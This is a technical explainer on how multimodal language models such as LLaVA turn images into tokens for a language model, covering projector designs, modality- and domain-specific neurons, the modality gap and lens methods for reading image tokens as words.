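# How multimodal language models project images into word-embedding space, and the neurons specific to a modality or domain

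## How an image becomes input to a language model

A multimodal language model, abbreviated in papers as MLLM, VLM or LVLM, is a language model that also accepts images, audio or video. Many open models share a design that *MMNeuron* (Huo, Yan and colleagues, 2024) lists among the dominant ones. A vision network turns the image into a few hundred vectors. A small trained module converts those vectors to the size the language model uses for words, and the language model then processes them in a single sequence with the user's question.

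The plan is a little puzzling, because the language model may have learned only from text before it received any image vectors. Some researchers ask what the converted vectors encode and whether they resemble words. Others search the network for neurons that respond mainly to one kind of signal, such as images rather than text, or to one kind of picture, such as medical scans or satellite photographs.

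### One image through LLaVA

Much of this research uses LLaVA, the Large Language and Vision Assistant. Liu, Li and colleagues built it in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) from two existing networks: CLIP, a vision network trained to match pictures with captions, and Vicuna, a chat model derived from Meta's LLaMA. The sizes below are for the 7-billion-parameter version of its successor, LLaVA-1.5. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) lists that model's parts as a 24-layer CLIP encoder for 336-pixel images, a two-layer projector and a 32-layer Vicuna-7B.

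The image is first resized to 336 by 336 pixels. The vision encoder, here CLIP, cuts it into 24 × 24 = 576 square patches, each 14 pixels wide and made up of 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values. The encoder maps each patch to a vector of 1,024 numbers, adds information about the patch's position and passes all 576 vectors through its layers. These layers combine information from different patches, so the vector for a patch that shows a wheel can also carry information about the car around it. The result is a table Z with 576 rows and 1,024 columns.

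Vicuna-7B represents each word, or piece of a word, by a vector of 4,096 numbers, so CLIP's vectors do not fit. The projector is the trained module that makes them fit:

H = proj(Z)

H has 576 rows and 4,096 columns. Each row is one image token (also called a visual token). The projector applies the same function to each row separately, so it cannot move information between patches. In the first LLaVA, this function was multiplication by a single matrix W, which has about 4.2 million entries for a 4,096-wide language model. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced it for LLaVA-1.5 with a small multilayer perceptron (MLP), which consists of two matrices with a non-linear function between them. The MLP has roughly 21 million weights, or 0.3 per cent of the whole model.

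The question takes a shorter path. A tokenizer splits it into text tokens, and each token picks out its own row from an embedding matrix, which in Vicuna has 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers. The language model then receives both sets of vectors, one after the other:

answer = LM([H, text])

A 20-token question makes a sequence of 596 vectors, 576 of which come from the image. The order of image and text can vary. During training, Liu and colleagues randomly placed the image before or after the first question. In *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026), a small cybersecurity model with a LLaVA-style design, the projected vectors replace an image placeholder in the text, and the decoder then processes them exactly like text tokens.

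The projector is usually described as mapping images "into word-embedding space", but this guarantees only that its outputs have the same number of dimensions as word embeddings. Vicuna's words occupy 32,000 fixed points in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The projector's outputs can land anywhere in that space, including regions where no word lies, so whether they lie near word embeddings is an empirical question.

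### What happens inside the language model

From here on the network holds one vector per position and updates it layer by layer. The vector at position i after layer ℓ is the hidden state, which Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, write as h with the position below and the layer above. At layer 0 it is simply the input, an image token or a word embedding. Each of the 32 layers then adds two things to it. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, write the update, without the normalisation steps, as

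h^ℓ = h^(ℓ−1) + a^ℓ + m^ℓ

where a is the output of attention and m the output of the feed-forward network.

Attention moves information between positions. Each position computes weights for itself and every earlier position, then combines their contents using those weights. In a LLaVA-type model, a position cannot use information from later positions, so if the image comes before the question, the hidden states of the image tokens cannot depend on the question. Attention at the text positions has to retrieve the relevant image information. The feed-forward network processes each position separately.

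After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. One high-scoring token becomes the first token of the answer. The model appends it to the sequence and repeats the process to choose the next one. Because each hidden state is a running sum, researchers can split the final scores into contributions from individual layers or neurons.

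### Other ways of joining image and text

LLaVA's design is simple but produces long sequences, because every patch occupies a position and doubling an image's side length quadruples the number of patches. LLaVA-1.5's high-resolution variant splits a large image into tiles, encodes each tile separately and adds a shrunken copy of the whole image for context. LLaVA-NeXT, the next model in the family, also joins the tokens of several crops into one long sequence. Much of the variety among connecting modules comes from attempts to avoid such long sequences.

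Plain projection is still common all the same. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) describes a single linear layer between encoder and language model, which leaves the attention mechanism of the decoder as it was. *VisionPangu* (2026), a model of 1.7 billion parameters, has an MLP. At the other end of the scale, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, trained a projector of 50 million parameters to connect the vision encoder of one large open model, Kimi K2.6, to GLM 5.2 and 5.3, which had no vision of their own. (That so shallow a module suffices is a result of training experiments.)

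Some models reduce the number of image vectors before or during projection. Google's Gemma 3 divides an 896 × 896-pixel image into 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches. It then averages neighbouring vectors down to a 16 × 16 grid, and a linear layer projects the resulting 256 vectors (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). In Qwen3-VL, from Alibaba's Qwen team, a two-layer MLP compresses each 2 × 2 block of encoder vectors into one image token (Qwen3-VL technical report, 2025). Qwen3-VL accepts images at their original resolution, so the number of tokens varies with the image.

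A Q-Former compresses the image much more. This module, introduced with BLIP-2, holds a fixed set of learned query vectors, 32 in that model. Each query attends to all the patch vectors and produces a weighted mixture of them, so the module outputs 32 vectors regardless of the number of patches. InstructBLIP, a successor that appears often in the neuron studies, also gives the user's instruction to the Q-Former, so what it selects from the image depends on the question. A Q-Former's outputs are harder to interpret than LLaVA's image tokens because they have no fixed location in the image, whereas each LLaVA token corresponds to a known square, even if it also carries context from elsewhere.

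Cross-attention gives a language model access to image features without assigning them positions in the text sequence. In DeepMind's Flamingo, extra attention layers between the language model's layers let text positions collect information from the image features, and a learned gate scales how much of the result enters the hidden state. Google's T5Gemma 2 uses a related design with a separate encoder and decoder. The encoder receives the same 256 image vectors as in Gemma 3. Each decoder layer derives its own keys and values (the vectors that attention compares and mixes) from the encoder's final states, and a merged attention step covers these together with the decoder's own text.

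One can also feed the image in at several depths. *DeepStack* (2024) starts with ordinary image tokens X at the input and adds further groups of image vectors, X¹, X² and so on, to the hidden states at the same positions after successive layers:

H¹ = P₁(X) + X¹
H² = P₂(H¹) + X²

P₁ and P₂ stand for the first two layers of the language model. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026) gives the sizes for a square photograph. One 336-pixel view supplies the usual 576 tokens at the input. A 672-pixel version supplies four more groups of 576, which the model adds one at a time, one after each of its first four layers. The model therefore takes in 2,880 image vectors, but the image occupies only 576 positions.

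Qwen3-VL uses the same mechanism but injects different extra vectors. They come from three intermediate levels of the vision encoder, each with its own projector, and enter at the first three layers of the language model. According to Du and colleagues, IBM's small open model Granite Vision 4.1 injects image features seven times after the input. Three of these injections carry intermediate encoder features, and four come from Q-Formers that cover the image spatially. Inspecting only the input vectors of such a model therefore misses part of what the image contributes.

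All these designs attach vision to a language model through a separate vision encoder. Google's Gemma 4 models learn from images and text together during pre-training, and most still have an encoder, with frozen weights. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the 12-billion-parameter model has no encoder and was trained from scratch on raw patches of 48 × 48 pixels. One matrix multiplication with 35 million parameters replaces the 550-million-parameter encoder of the larger models, and the network adds a position signal based on each patch's coordinates. Similarly, each 40 milliseconds of audio becomes a vector of 640 numbers, which a projection maps directly into the embedding space. The projection and the word embeddings develop together in such a model, so text alone does not determine the space into which images and audio are projected.

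*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a model that needs no projector because it adds image codes to the vocabulary of the earlier text model, Apertus 1.0. Each code has its own vocabulary entry, as a word does. A separate image tokenizer converts a 512-pixel picture into a 32 × 32 grid of these codes, or 1,024 in total. The tokenizer learned only to reconstruct pixels, not to match images to captions, as CLIP did.

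The two neuron studies named so far, by Huo and colleagues and by Pan and colleagues, both examine LLaVA models, which use projection, and InstructBLIP, which uses a Q-Former. The same neurons or layers may not matter in a model like Qwen3-VL, which also receives image content after the first layer.

### Neurons, and what it means for one to be active

The word "neuron" has a narrow meaning in this literature. A feed-forward network widens the vector at one position, applies a non-linear function to each of the resulting numbers and narrows it again. In Vicuna-7B the widths run from 4,096 to 11,008 and back to 4,096. A neuron is one of the 11,008 intermediate units. Pan and colleagues write the computation as

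m = W_out · σ(W_in · x)

where x is the incoming vector and σ the non-linear function. Each neuron i produces one number oᵢ, its activation, and owns one column wᵢ of the matrix W_out. The output m is the sum of all the products oᵢ·wᵢ. A neuron therefore always pushes the hidden state along the same line, and its activation sets how far and in which of the two directions. Pan and colleagues give the share of parameters as one reason to look here: feed-forward networks hold about two-thirds of a transformer's weights.

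In older networks σ was often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron in such a network is naturally called "active" when its activation is above zero, because otherwise it adds nothing to the hidden state. Huo and colleagues use the same threshold for multimodal models, describing it as a convention and citing Nair and Hinton's 2010 paper on rectified units.

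LLaMA-type models, Vicuna among them, have a different kind of unit. Two matrices widen the incoming vector side by side, and the network multiplies their results number by number:

o = SiLU(W_gate · x) × (W_up · x)

SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) is a smooth version of ReLU. It is positive for positive z and negative for negative z, with a minimum of about −0.28, and it approaches zero as z becomes more negative. The formula in *MMNeuron* does not include the second factor that the gate multiplies, and a threshold on the activation function's output tests only the gate.

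Suppose a neuron's gate input is −1 and its second factor is 4. SiLU(−1) is about −0.27, so the product is about −1.1, and the neuron changes the hidden state even though it counts as inactive. If the gate input is instead 2 and the second factor is −3, the neuron counts as active, but the product is about −5.3, so it pushes the hidden state against the direction of the neuron's own column. "Active above zero" is still a usable rule for counting how often a gate opens, but it does not measure how strongly the neuron acts or in which direction.

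Huo and colleagues give the number of neurons in LLaVA-NeXT 7B as 454,700, and the layer widths reproduce the figure. The language model has 32 layers of 11,008 neurons, the CLIP encoder 24 layers of 4,096, and the projector a single row of 4,096 between its two matrices:

32 × 11,008 + 24 × 4,096 + 4,096 = 352,256 + 98,304 + 4,096 = 454,656

More than three-quarters of the neurons are thus in the language model. The first LLaVA's linear projector would have contributed none, since it has no non-linear function. InstructBLIP has 665,600 neurons by the same study's count, and because it also contains Vicuna-7B, the extra neurons are in its vision encoder and Q-Former. Every neuron produces an activation at every position. For the 596-vector sequence above, the language model alone computes about 210 million activations before the first word of the answer, so studies of neurons work with frequencies,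 averages and rankings.

### Modality and domain

Modality means the kind of signal: image, text or audio. In the studies discussed here, domain means the kind of picture. A chest X-ray and a satellite photograph have the same modality but different domains. A scanned invoice consists mostly of words, but it reaches the model as pixels, so its modality is image and its domain is documents. Huo and colleagues compare five domains (everyday scenes, medicine, documents, driving and remote sensing), using one set of questions about pictures for each.

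A domain-specific neuron is active mainly on inputs from one domain, such as medicine, while a modality-specific neuron matters mainly for the tokens of one modality. To find domain-specific neurons, researchers compare whole inputs, each a picture with its question, so both the wording of medical questions and the look of medical images can affect the result. To find modality-specific neurons, they can compare the 576 image tokens with the 20 text tokens within a single input.

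A position's modality refers only to the type of input it initially received. When the image comes before the question, text positions can take in image content from the first attention step, and a "text" hidden state may hold more of that content with each further layer.

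## Training experiments: how little must be learned to connect vision to language

One way to find out which part of a model is responsible for an ability is to freeze some of its weights, train the rest and measure how well the model performs. If a language model trained only on text can describe photographs with its own weights frozen, then everything it needed for the task was either already in the model or came through the part that was trained.

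### From Frozen to a single matrix

In *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind described an early system of this kind, called Frozen. They fixed the weights of a 7-billion-parameter language model trained on web text, then trained a vision network from scratch to supply it with input. The vision network turned each image into two vectors the size of word embeddings, which were placed before the caption. During training on about three million captioned images, they backpropagated the error in the predicted caption through the language model but updated only the vision network.

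Frozen had learned only to write captions, but it could also answer some questions about pictures. On VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, it scored 29.5 per cent with no worked examples in the prompt and 38.2 per cent with four. Many of the answers can be guessed from the question alone, so Tsimpoukelli and colleagues also trained a blind version on blacked-out images. It scored 26.2 and 33.3 per cent, so seeing the picture added only three to five points.

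When the team updated the language model's weights as well, the scores fell to 24.0 and 29.2 per cent, and a system trained from scratch on the captions scored zero. According to the team, the first drop occurred because there were far fewer captions than texts the language model had learned from, so fine-tuning on them damaged its ability to generalise. Knowledge from text also carried over to pictures. Shown an aeroplane and asked who invented it, Frozen could name the Wright brothers, although its training captions had general words such as "person" in place of proper names.

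Frozen's vision network was trained entirely through the language model, so its output could take whatever format suited that model. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) prevented this by freezing both the pretrained vision encoders and the pretrained language model, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They trained only a single linear map from each encoder to GPT-J, using captions, and called the method LiMBeR. For the CLIP encoder they used, the map has 3,072 × 4,096 weights, or about 12.6 million.

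Their encoders differed in how much language supervision they had in training. CLIP had learned from full captions. An NF-ResNet-50 had learned to sort images into named classes, a weaker form of language supervision. BEIT had learned only to fill in hidden parts of images. The captioning scores below are CIDEr-D, which gives a caption a higher score for using the informative words that people used for the same image. NoCaps and COCO are sets of captioned photographs, and the last two columns give the percentage of correct answers on VQAv2.

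| Vision encoder | NoCaps | COCO | Questions, no examples | Questions, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 43.9 | 54.9 | 33.3 | 40.3 |
| NF-ResNet-50 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 27.6 | 39.2 |
| BEIT | 18.9 | 22.3 | 24.9 | 31.7 |
| BEIT, then trained on class labels | 45.3 | 51.0 | – | – |
| NF-ResNet-50 with random weights | 5.0 | 4.8 | 25.3 | 37.4 |
| No image | – | – | 20.6 | 37.0 |

With CLIP, the linear map, a single matrix, did better at captioning than the team's own version of MAGMA, which scored 38.7 on NoCaps and 47.5 on COCO. MAGMA uses the same two networks but also tunes the image encoder and adds small trainable modules to the language model.

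The ranking of encoders follows the amount of language in their training, but the comparison between CLIP and NF-ResNet-50 is confounded because CLIP supplied 144 vectors per image and NF-ResNet-50 only two. The two BEIT rows are better evidence because both use the same architecture. Training on class labels raised the COCO score from 22.3 to 51.0.

Merullo and colleagues then tested what information plain BEIT's features conveyed to the language model. On photographs of 50 kinds of animal, captions named the right animal 59 per cent of the time with CLIP, 43 per cent with NF-ResNet-50 and 13 per cent with BEIT. When the captions were wrong, the animals named with BEIT were about as close to the right one, in a standard taxonomy of word meanings, as those named with CLIP. BEIT's features seem to have conveyed that an animal was small, furry and lived in woods, but often not whether it was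 a squirrel or a rabbit. Simple classifiers trained directly on BEIT's features also tended to struggle with fine categories, so these distinctions were probably not lost in the linear map.

The question-answering scores deserve more caution. With four examples, CLIP beat the model that saw no image by little more than three points, and BEIT fell below it. With no examples CLIP's lead looks large, but even the random encoder gained almost five points over no image at all, presumably because trained prompt vectors help the model settle into the task whatever they contain. The captioning results are the stronger evidence: a random encoder was nearly useless there, so the map cannot manufacture content that the encoder has not already organised. (A later study searched the same kind of system for the neurons that turn image content into words.)

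### LLaVA's two training stages

LLaVA's training combines these approaches in sequence, keeping the vision encoder, CLIP, frozen throughout. The first stage also freezes the language model and trains only the projector, on images with captions. The second stage trains both the projector and the language model on conversations and questions about images.

Both stages use the ordinary objective of language modelling. Krojer and colleagues write it for a caption with tokens y as

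L = −Σ log p(yₜ | y₍<t₎, image)

where the sum runs over the caption's tokens only. For every token the model pays a penalty that grows as the probability it gave to the correct token shrinks. The projector learns from this penalty alone. No term in the formula compares an image token with a word embedding, and the projector gains nothing by producing something word-like unless that happens to improve the caption. A low loss therefore shows that a usable map from images to text exists, which is weaker than showing that image tokens resemble words.

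The second stage makes the result harder to interpret because the language model can also adapt to the image tokens. Some researchers who want to study the tokens therefore skip it. Krojer and colleagues, for instance, train only the projector unless they state otherwise.

### Where does knowledge of a new domain go?

If the projector translates pictures for the language model, one would expect it to be the part that changes when a model learns to recognise, say, skin diseases. Verma, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Projection in Multimodal LLMs Doesn't Really Project Visual Attributes*, tested this idea on LLaVA-1.5. (The paper first appeared under the title *Mysterious Projections*.) They used four sets of labelled images:

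- 2,598 photographs of leaves in 17 classes of plant disease
- 5,640 images of 47 textures, such as "polka-dotted"
- 19,561 images of 23 skin conditions
- 10,461 pictures from social media during disasters, in four classes

They fine-tuned the model twice on each set, once changing only the projector and once changing both the projector and the language model. The model had to pick the right label from a list. They also trained a small separate classifier, called a probe, on the image tokens alone to see what the projector's output contained. The table gives F1 scores averaged over classes, where 1 is perfect.

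| Domain | Model: before | Model: projector tuned | Model: both tuned | Probe: before | Probe: projector tuned | Probe: both tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant disease | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Textures | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Skin disease | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Disasters | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

In every case, fine-tuning improved the model's answers, but the probe did worse afterwards. Verma and colleagues conclude that the language model identifies a domain's visual attributes, even when its weights are frozen, and that retraining the projector only helps it use what it already has.

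The first half of the finding seems solid. The original model's image tokens already contained much more about plant disease (0.57) than the model could express (0.11), so the bottleneck was in using the information. The conclusion about where the attributes "are" goes further than the design supports. When only the projector changes, all of the improvement must come from changes in the image tokens, so the projector did learn something relevant to the domain. It could not have added information about the image, because its output is a fixed function of CLIP's features and can only keep, drop or rearrange what they contain.

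The result may also depend on the probe, which averages all 576 image tokens before classifying. A diseased spot that covers five patches barely changes that average, while attention in the language model can pick out those five. Retraining the projector may well have made the information easier for attention to find and harder for an averaging probe to detect. The experiment also covers only one model with one type of projector. Still, it counts against the idea that the projector is a translator that learns a new vocabulary for each domain, and it gives a reason to look for domain-specific neurons inside the language model as well as in the projector.

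### Image vectors and word vectors lie apart

Researchers had already seen image and text vectors stay apart in CLIP itself, even though CLIP's training rewards it for matching them. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, passed 5,000 photographs and their captions through CLIP, which gives each a vector of length 1, and measured the distance between the centres of the two groups:

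gap = ‖mean of image vectors − mean of caption vectors‖

They found a gap of 0.82, which they call the modality gap. Two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart.

Part of their explanation is the cone effect, in which the vectors that a deep network produces point in similar directions, as if confined to a narrow cone. This is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Unrelated directions in a space of several hundred dimensions have a cosine similarity close to 0. In the three trained networks that Liang and colleagues examined, the average between two random outputs of the same network was 0.47 to 0.56. In an untrained network, it was 0.99. Each set of random starting weights gives a different cone, so the outputs of CLIP's two encoders start in different regions of the space.

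Training then preserves the gap between image and caption vectors. Shifting CLIP's two sets of vectors towards each other raised the training loss. A model that started training with almost no gap (0.04) finished with a gap of 0.75, while one initialized in the ordinary way went from 1.19 to 1.30.

The cause of the modality gap remains in dispute. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that the gap still appeared in a simulation without the suspected factors, including the separate cones. It attributes the gap to the contrastive loss, the objective that pulls matching pairs together and pushes others apart. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including insufficient training and captions that carry less information than their images. According to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*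 (2026), a mechanistic account is still missing. *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reports that both the cones and the gap are more pronounced for medical data, which vary less than everyday photographs.

CLIP works despite the gap because its usual task is ranking. To label a photograph, it compares one image vector x with several caption vectors y. If every caption vector shifts by the same vector c, each score changes from x·y to x·y + x·c. The added term is the same for every caption, so the ranking does not change. Closing the gap afterwards does not necessarily help, and in two of the attempts that *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* reviews, researchers found that it can hurt.

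These measurements concern CLIP's final shared space, which LLaVA's image tokens never enter, so whether a similar separation exists in the language model has to be tested separately. Shukor and Cord (2024) did this in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, using frozen language models of up to 7 billion parameters, mainly Vicuna. In one set-up, they trained a separate connecting module for each dataset of images, video or audio. In the other, they used a variant of LLaVA-1.5 with a frozen language model, no first training stage and a small transformer in place of the MLP. After each layer, they computed the cosine similarity between the average hidden state at the image, video or audio positions and the average at the text positions.

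Vectors of the same kind closely resembled each other, but the cosine similarity between vectors of different kinds was only about 0.1 in the first set-up and 0.15 in the second. Images, video and audio also seemed to occupy different cones. The non-text vectors were longer than the text vectors, at least in the early layers, and changed less from layer to layer. So the projector had not made image vectors indistinguishable from text vectors to the language model.

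How can the model use them, then? The argument about CLIP's rankings carries over to attention, at least roughly. Suppose each image token is the sum of a part c that all image tokens share and a part sᵢ that describes its own patch. A text position with query q scores image token i, leaving aside normalisation and position signals, as

q·K(c + sᵢ) = q·Kc + q·Ksᵢ

where K is the matrix that produces attention keys. The first term is the same for every image token, so it affects how much attention the image gets as a whole, while the second term alone decides which patch wins. Meanwhile the cosine depends mostly on the shared part. If c has length 10 and each sᵢ has length 1 and is perpendicular to c and to the others, any two image tokens have a cosine of 100/101, or 0.99, although their contents have nothing in common. Two groups can thus sit in separate cones and still carry differences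 that the same weights can read.

Shukor and Cord's findings are compatible with this. Inside the layers, just after attention and before the result joins the running sum, the similarity between image and text rose to 0.45 in the first set-up and 0.58 in the second. Layer normalisation also brings the vectors to comparable lengths before each computation. They infer that the transformer architecture is a main reason frozen language models can handle non-text input. This is plausible, but all the language models they tested are transformers with the same running sum, so the experiments did not vary the proposed cause.

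Shukor and Cord also tested whether images and text use the same weights. For each dataset they kept the weights with the highest importance, a score that combines a weight's size with the strength of its input, and compared the resulting sets. The overlap, measured as the shared weights divided by all weights in either set, was 0.69 between two sets of questions about images, 0.67 between image questions and audio captions, and 0.65 between image questions and plain text. The small drop across modalities is more interesting than the overlap itself, because two random selections that each keep 70 per cent of the weights would already overlap by 0.54, and a weight's size is the same whatever the input. Shukor and Cord acknowledge that a small number of modality-specific weights may exist.

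*LangBridge* (2025), by contrast, reports that image vectors from an MLP projector lie particularly close to the embeddings of related words. Both observations may be right, since the word nearest to an image token can be a fitting one even when all words are far away, but reading vectors as words has its own pitfalls.

### Projectors that mix vocabulary entries

If ordinary projectors leave image tokens outside the region of words, one can build a projector that has no choice. Masry, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *AlignVLM*, make every image token a weighted average of the language model's own word embeddings. Their connector first converts the feature f of an image patch into one weight for each entry in the vocabulary, and then mixes the entries:

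p = softmax(LayerNorm(W₂ · LayerNorm(W₁ · f)))
image token = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + p_V e_V

The softmax makes all the weights positive and sum to 1, and e₁ to e_V are the word embeddings, which number about 128,000. W₂ starts as a copy of the language model's unembedding matrix, so the connector initially treats a patch somewhat like a hidden state that the model is about to convert into a word.

*Ovis* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024), from Alibaba, looks similar but mixes embeddings from a second table of 131,072 "visual words", which are learned from scratch. Each image token is a weighted average of these embeddings, so the method resembles a language model's word lookup without tying image tokens to the location of any word in embedding space.

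Masry and colleagues compared connectors on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 with the same training data. Averaged over nine benchmarks, mostly of documents, charts and tables, a Perceiver Resampler (a relative of the Q-Former) scored 50.7, an MLP 53.1, an Ovis-style table 54.7 and their mixture of word embeddings 58.8. The mixture beat the MLP by almost ten points on questions about Wikipedia tables (38.6 against 28.9), but by only 1.4 on reading forms. When the team added strong random noise to the vision encoder's output, the MLP version dropped from 53.1 to 27.5, while the mixture lost less than two points.

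This result does not prove that language models work better with visual input built from word embeddings. Masry and colleagues argue that the mixtures stay in the region that the language model learned to understand. But text training presents only single rows of the embedding table, never a blend of thousands, so the mixtures are also a new kind of input for the model. The team trained the whole model in the first two of its three stages, which gave the language model ample opportunity to adapt to the blends. The noise test did not include the Ovis-style connector, so it cannot show whether the robustness comes from the word embeddings or would come from any averaging with bounded weights.

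The mixtures do not look much like words either. Over 100 document images, the largest average weight on any one token was 0.0118. An average over many patches could be this flat even if each patch used only a few tokens. But documents are largely blank paper, so a single token shared by all blank patches would have stood out. The team found that white areas drew mainly on various punctuation marks. The model apparently uses tokens such as commas and full stops to represent empty space, which differs from their role in a sentence.

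### Do vision and language models converge?

LiMBeR's success suggests that networks trained on images and networks trained on text come to represent the world in similar ways, leaving little for a projector to learn. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) find that as vision and language models get larger, they agree more about which items are similar. They propose a strong form of the idea, that both are approaching a shared statistical model of reality.

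A common test compares a vision model with a language model on a set of captioned images. For each image, the test finds its nearest neighbours among the other images according to the vision model, and the nearest neighbours of its caption according to the language model. The score is the fraction of items that appear in both lists, so 2 out of 10 gives 0.2. Neither model needs to have been trained on the other's kind of data, and their vectors can differ in size.

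Several 2026 papers dispute how far the agreement goes. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the score drops as the set of images and captions grows. A larger set fills the neighbour lists with closer competitors, so one might expect this drop if the models share broad categories but differ in the details. The paper also finds that, among recent language models, stronger ones no longer match vision models better. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) argues that the trend still holds for newer models if the captions are clean and informative. Both papers find that vision and language models match each other much less well than two models of the same modality do.

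Gröger and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), challenge the hypothesis on technical grounds. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) summarises their criticism: part of the measured agreement may reflect chance correlations, which can arise more easily as models grow. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) raises a conceptual objection. It accepts that embeddings align but argues that a statistical model of reality is not itself a representation, so representations could not converge to it.

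*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) describes a text encoder with 109 million parameters, trained to predict representations instead of next words. Its alignment score with vision models was 0.184, against 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model more than 600 times larger. The paper concludes that next-word prediction is a very inefficient way to align text representations with vision. But the encoder was trained on texts that accompany images on the web, which are more likely than ordinary prose to describe what things look like, so the two models differ in training data as well as objective.

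Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) most directly dispute LiMBeR in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*. They argue that no linear map can align existing vision and language representations, that the mismatch comes from the data, and that larger models will not remove it. They also find that multimodal models built on better-aligned parts fail less often at tasks people find simple.

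This can be consistent with the earlier captioning results, because a caption uses only a small part of what an image contains. A linear map can carry that part without aligning the two spaces as a whole. Merullo and colleagues noted differences between the spaces that their map could not bridge. Such partial alignment would explain why a thin projector is enough to let a text-only model describe images, though much of the processing would still happen in the language model's own layers.

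## Reading image tokens as words

Average distances show where image tokens lie as a group, but not what the token for one patch contains. A more direct test is to look up the words whose vectors are most similar to that token and see whether they describe the patch. Researchers call such a lookup a lens. In their results, the share of readable tokens ranges from no better than chance to about two-thirds. Much of that range comes from which vectors they compare the tokens with and how strictly they judge the match.

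### Three lenses in one scheme

Krojer and colleagues describe the usual lenses as variants of one procedure. It needs a list of descriptions, such as words, and a reference vector rⱼ for each. To read a vector h, one

1. scores h against every reference vector: scoreⱼ = f(h, rⱼ)
2. picks the k highest scores, usually five
3. returns the descriptions that belong to them

The embedding lens takes its reference vectors from the language model's input embeddings e and scores them by cosine similarity:

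scoreⱼ = h·eⱼ / (‖h‖ ‖eⱼ‖)

The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, treats a hidden state from any layer as if it came from the last one. It multiplies the state by the unembedding matrix, so the score is a plain inner product with that matrix's vector uⱼ for each token:

scoreⱼ = h·uⱼ

The contextual lens compares h with hidden states that the language model produced while processing real sentences. If r is the hidden state of one word in one sentence after some layer, its score is

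score = h·r / (‖h‖ ‖r‖)

and the lens returns the word together with its sentence. LatentLens, the method of Krojer and colleagues, works this way.

Cosine similarity and the inner product can return different words even with the same reference vectors. Suppose h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and the vocabulary has only two words:

| Word | Reference vector | Cosine with h | Inner product with h |
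|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | 5 |
| the | (4, 0) | 0.6 | 12 |

Cosine similarity picks "dog", which points in exactly the same direction as h. The inner product picks "the", because its vector is four times as long. (Making h itself longer or shorter changes neither ranking.)

The logit lens also tends to return tokens that might come next, because the unembedding matrix was trained to predict the next token. On a picture of printed text, Krojer and colleagues found a patch where the contextual lens returned "couch", the word in the image, while the logit lens returned "potato". In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) also argue that logit lens readings cannot show whether a projected vector already held a meaning or the language model's layers added it. They instead use the embedding lens, which they call EmbedLens.

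All three lenses can go wrong when image tokens have a large part in common. Write an image token again as c + sᵢ, where c is the shared part and sᵢ describes patch i. The logit lens then gives word j the score

(c + sᵢ)·uⱼ = c·uⱼ + sᵢ·uⱼ

In attention, the shared part adds the same amount to every patch's score, so it does not affect which patch scores highest. Reading a patch as a word means ranking words, and the shared part adds a different amount, c·uⱼ, to each word's score. A large shared part can therefore put the same few words at the top for every patch. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) describes something like this in late layers, where the logit lens returned commas, "a" and "in" for image patches. After the researchers removed a component that they attribute to text in general, they got words such as "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck".

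### A test that found no words

Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, applied the embedding lens to the version of LiMBeR that connects BEIT to GPT-J. They projected 1,000 COCO photographs into 196 vectors each and found the five tokens nearest to each vector. They also found the five tokens nearest to each of 1,000 random vectors, and compared the results using CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to rate how well text fits an image.

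The words from real image tokens had a CLIPScore of 19.17 and those from random vectors 19.22, and the two distributions did not differ significantly (p > 0.5). Nouns from human captions of the same photographs scored 27.89, so CLIPScore can detect words that fit an image. For one patch of a photograph of a snowboarder, the nearest tokens were "heels", "merits", "flames", "platform" and "fledged". Schwettmann and colleagues conclude that the language model, not the projection, translates images into words.

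A few good patches would barely change an average over 196. If 2 per cent of the patches had scored as well as the human nouns and the rest like random vectors, the average would have risen by only 0.17. But the team also compared the highest BERTScores, which measure similarity to the human captions, and these did not differ from those for random vectors either.

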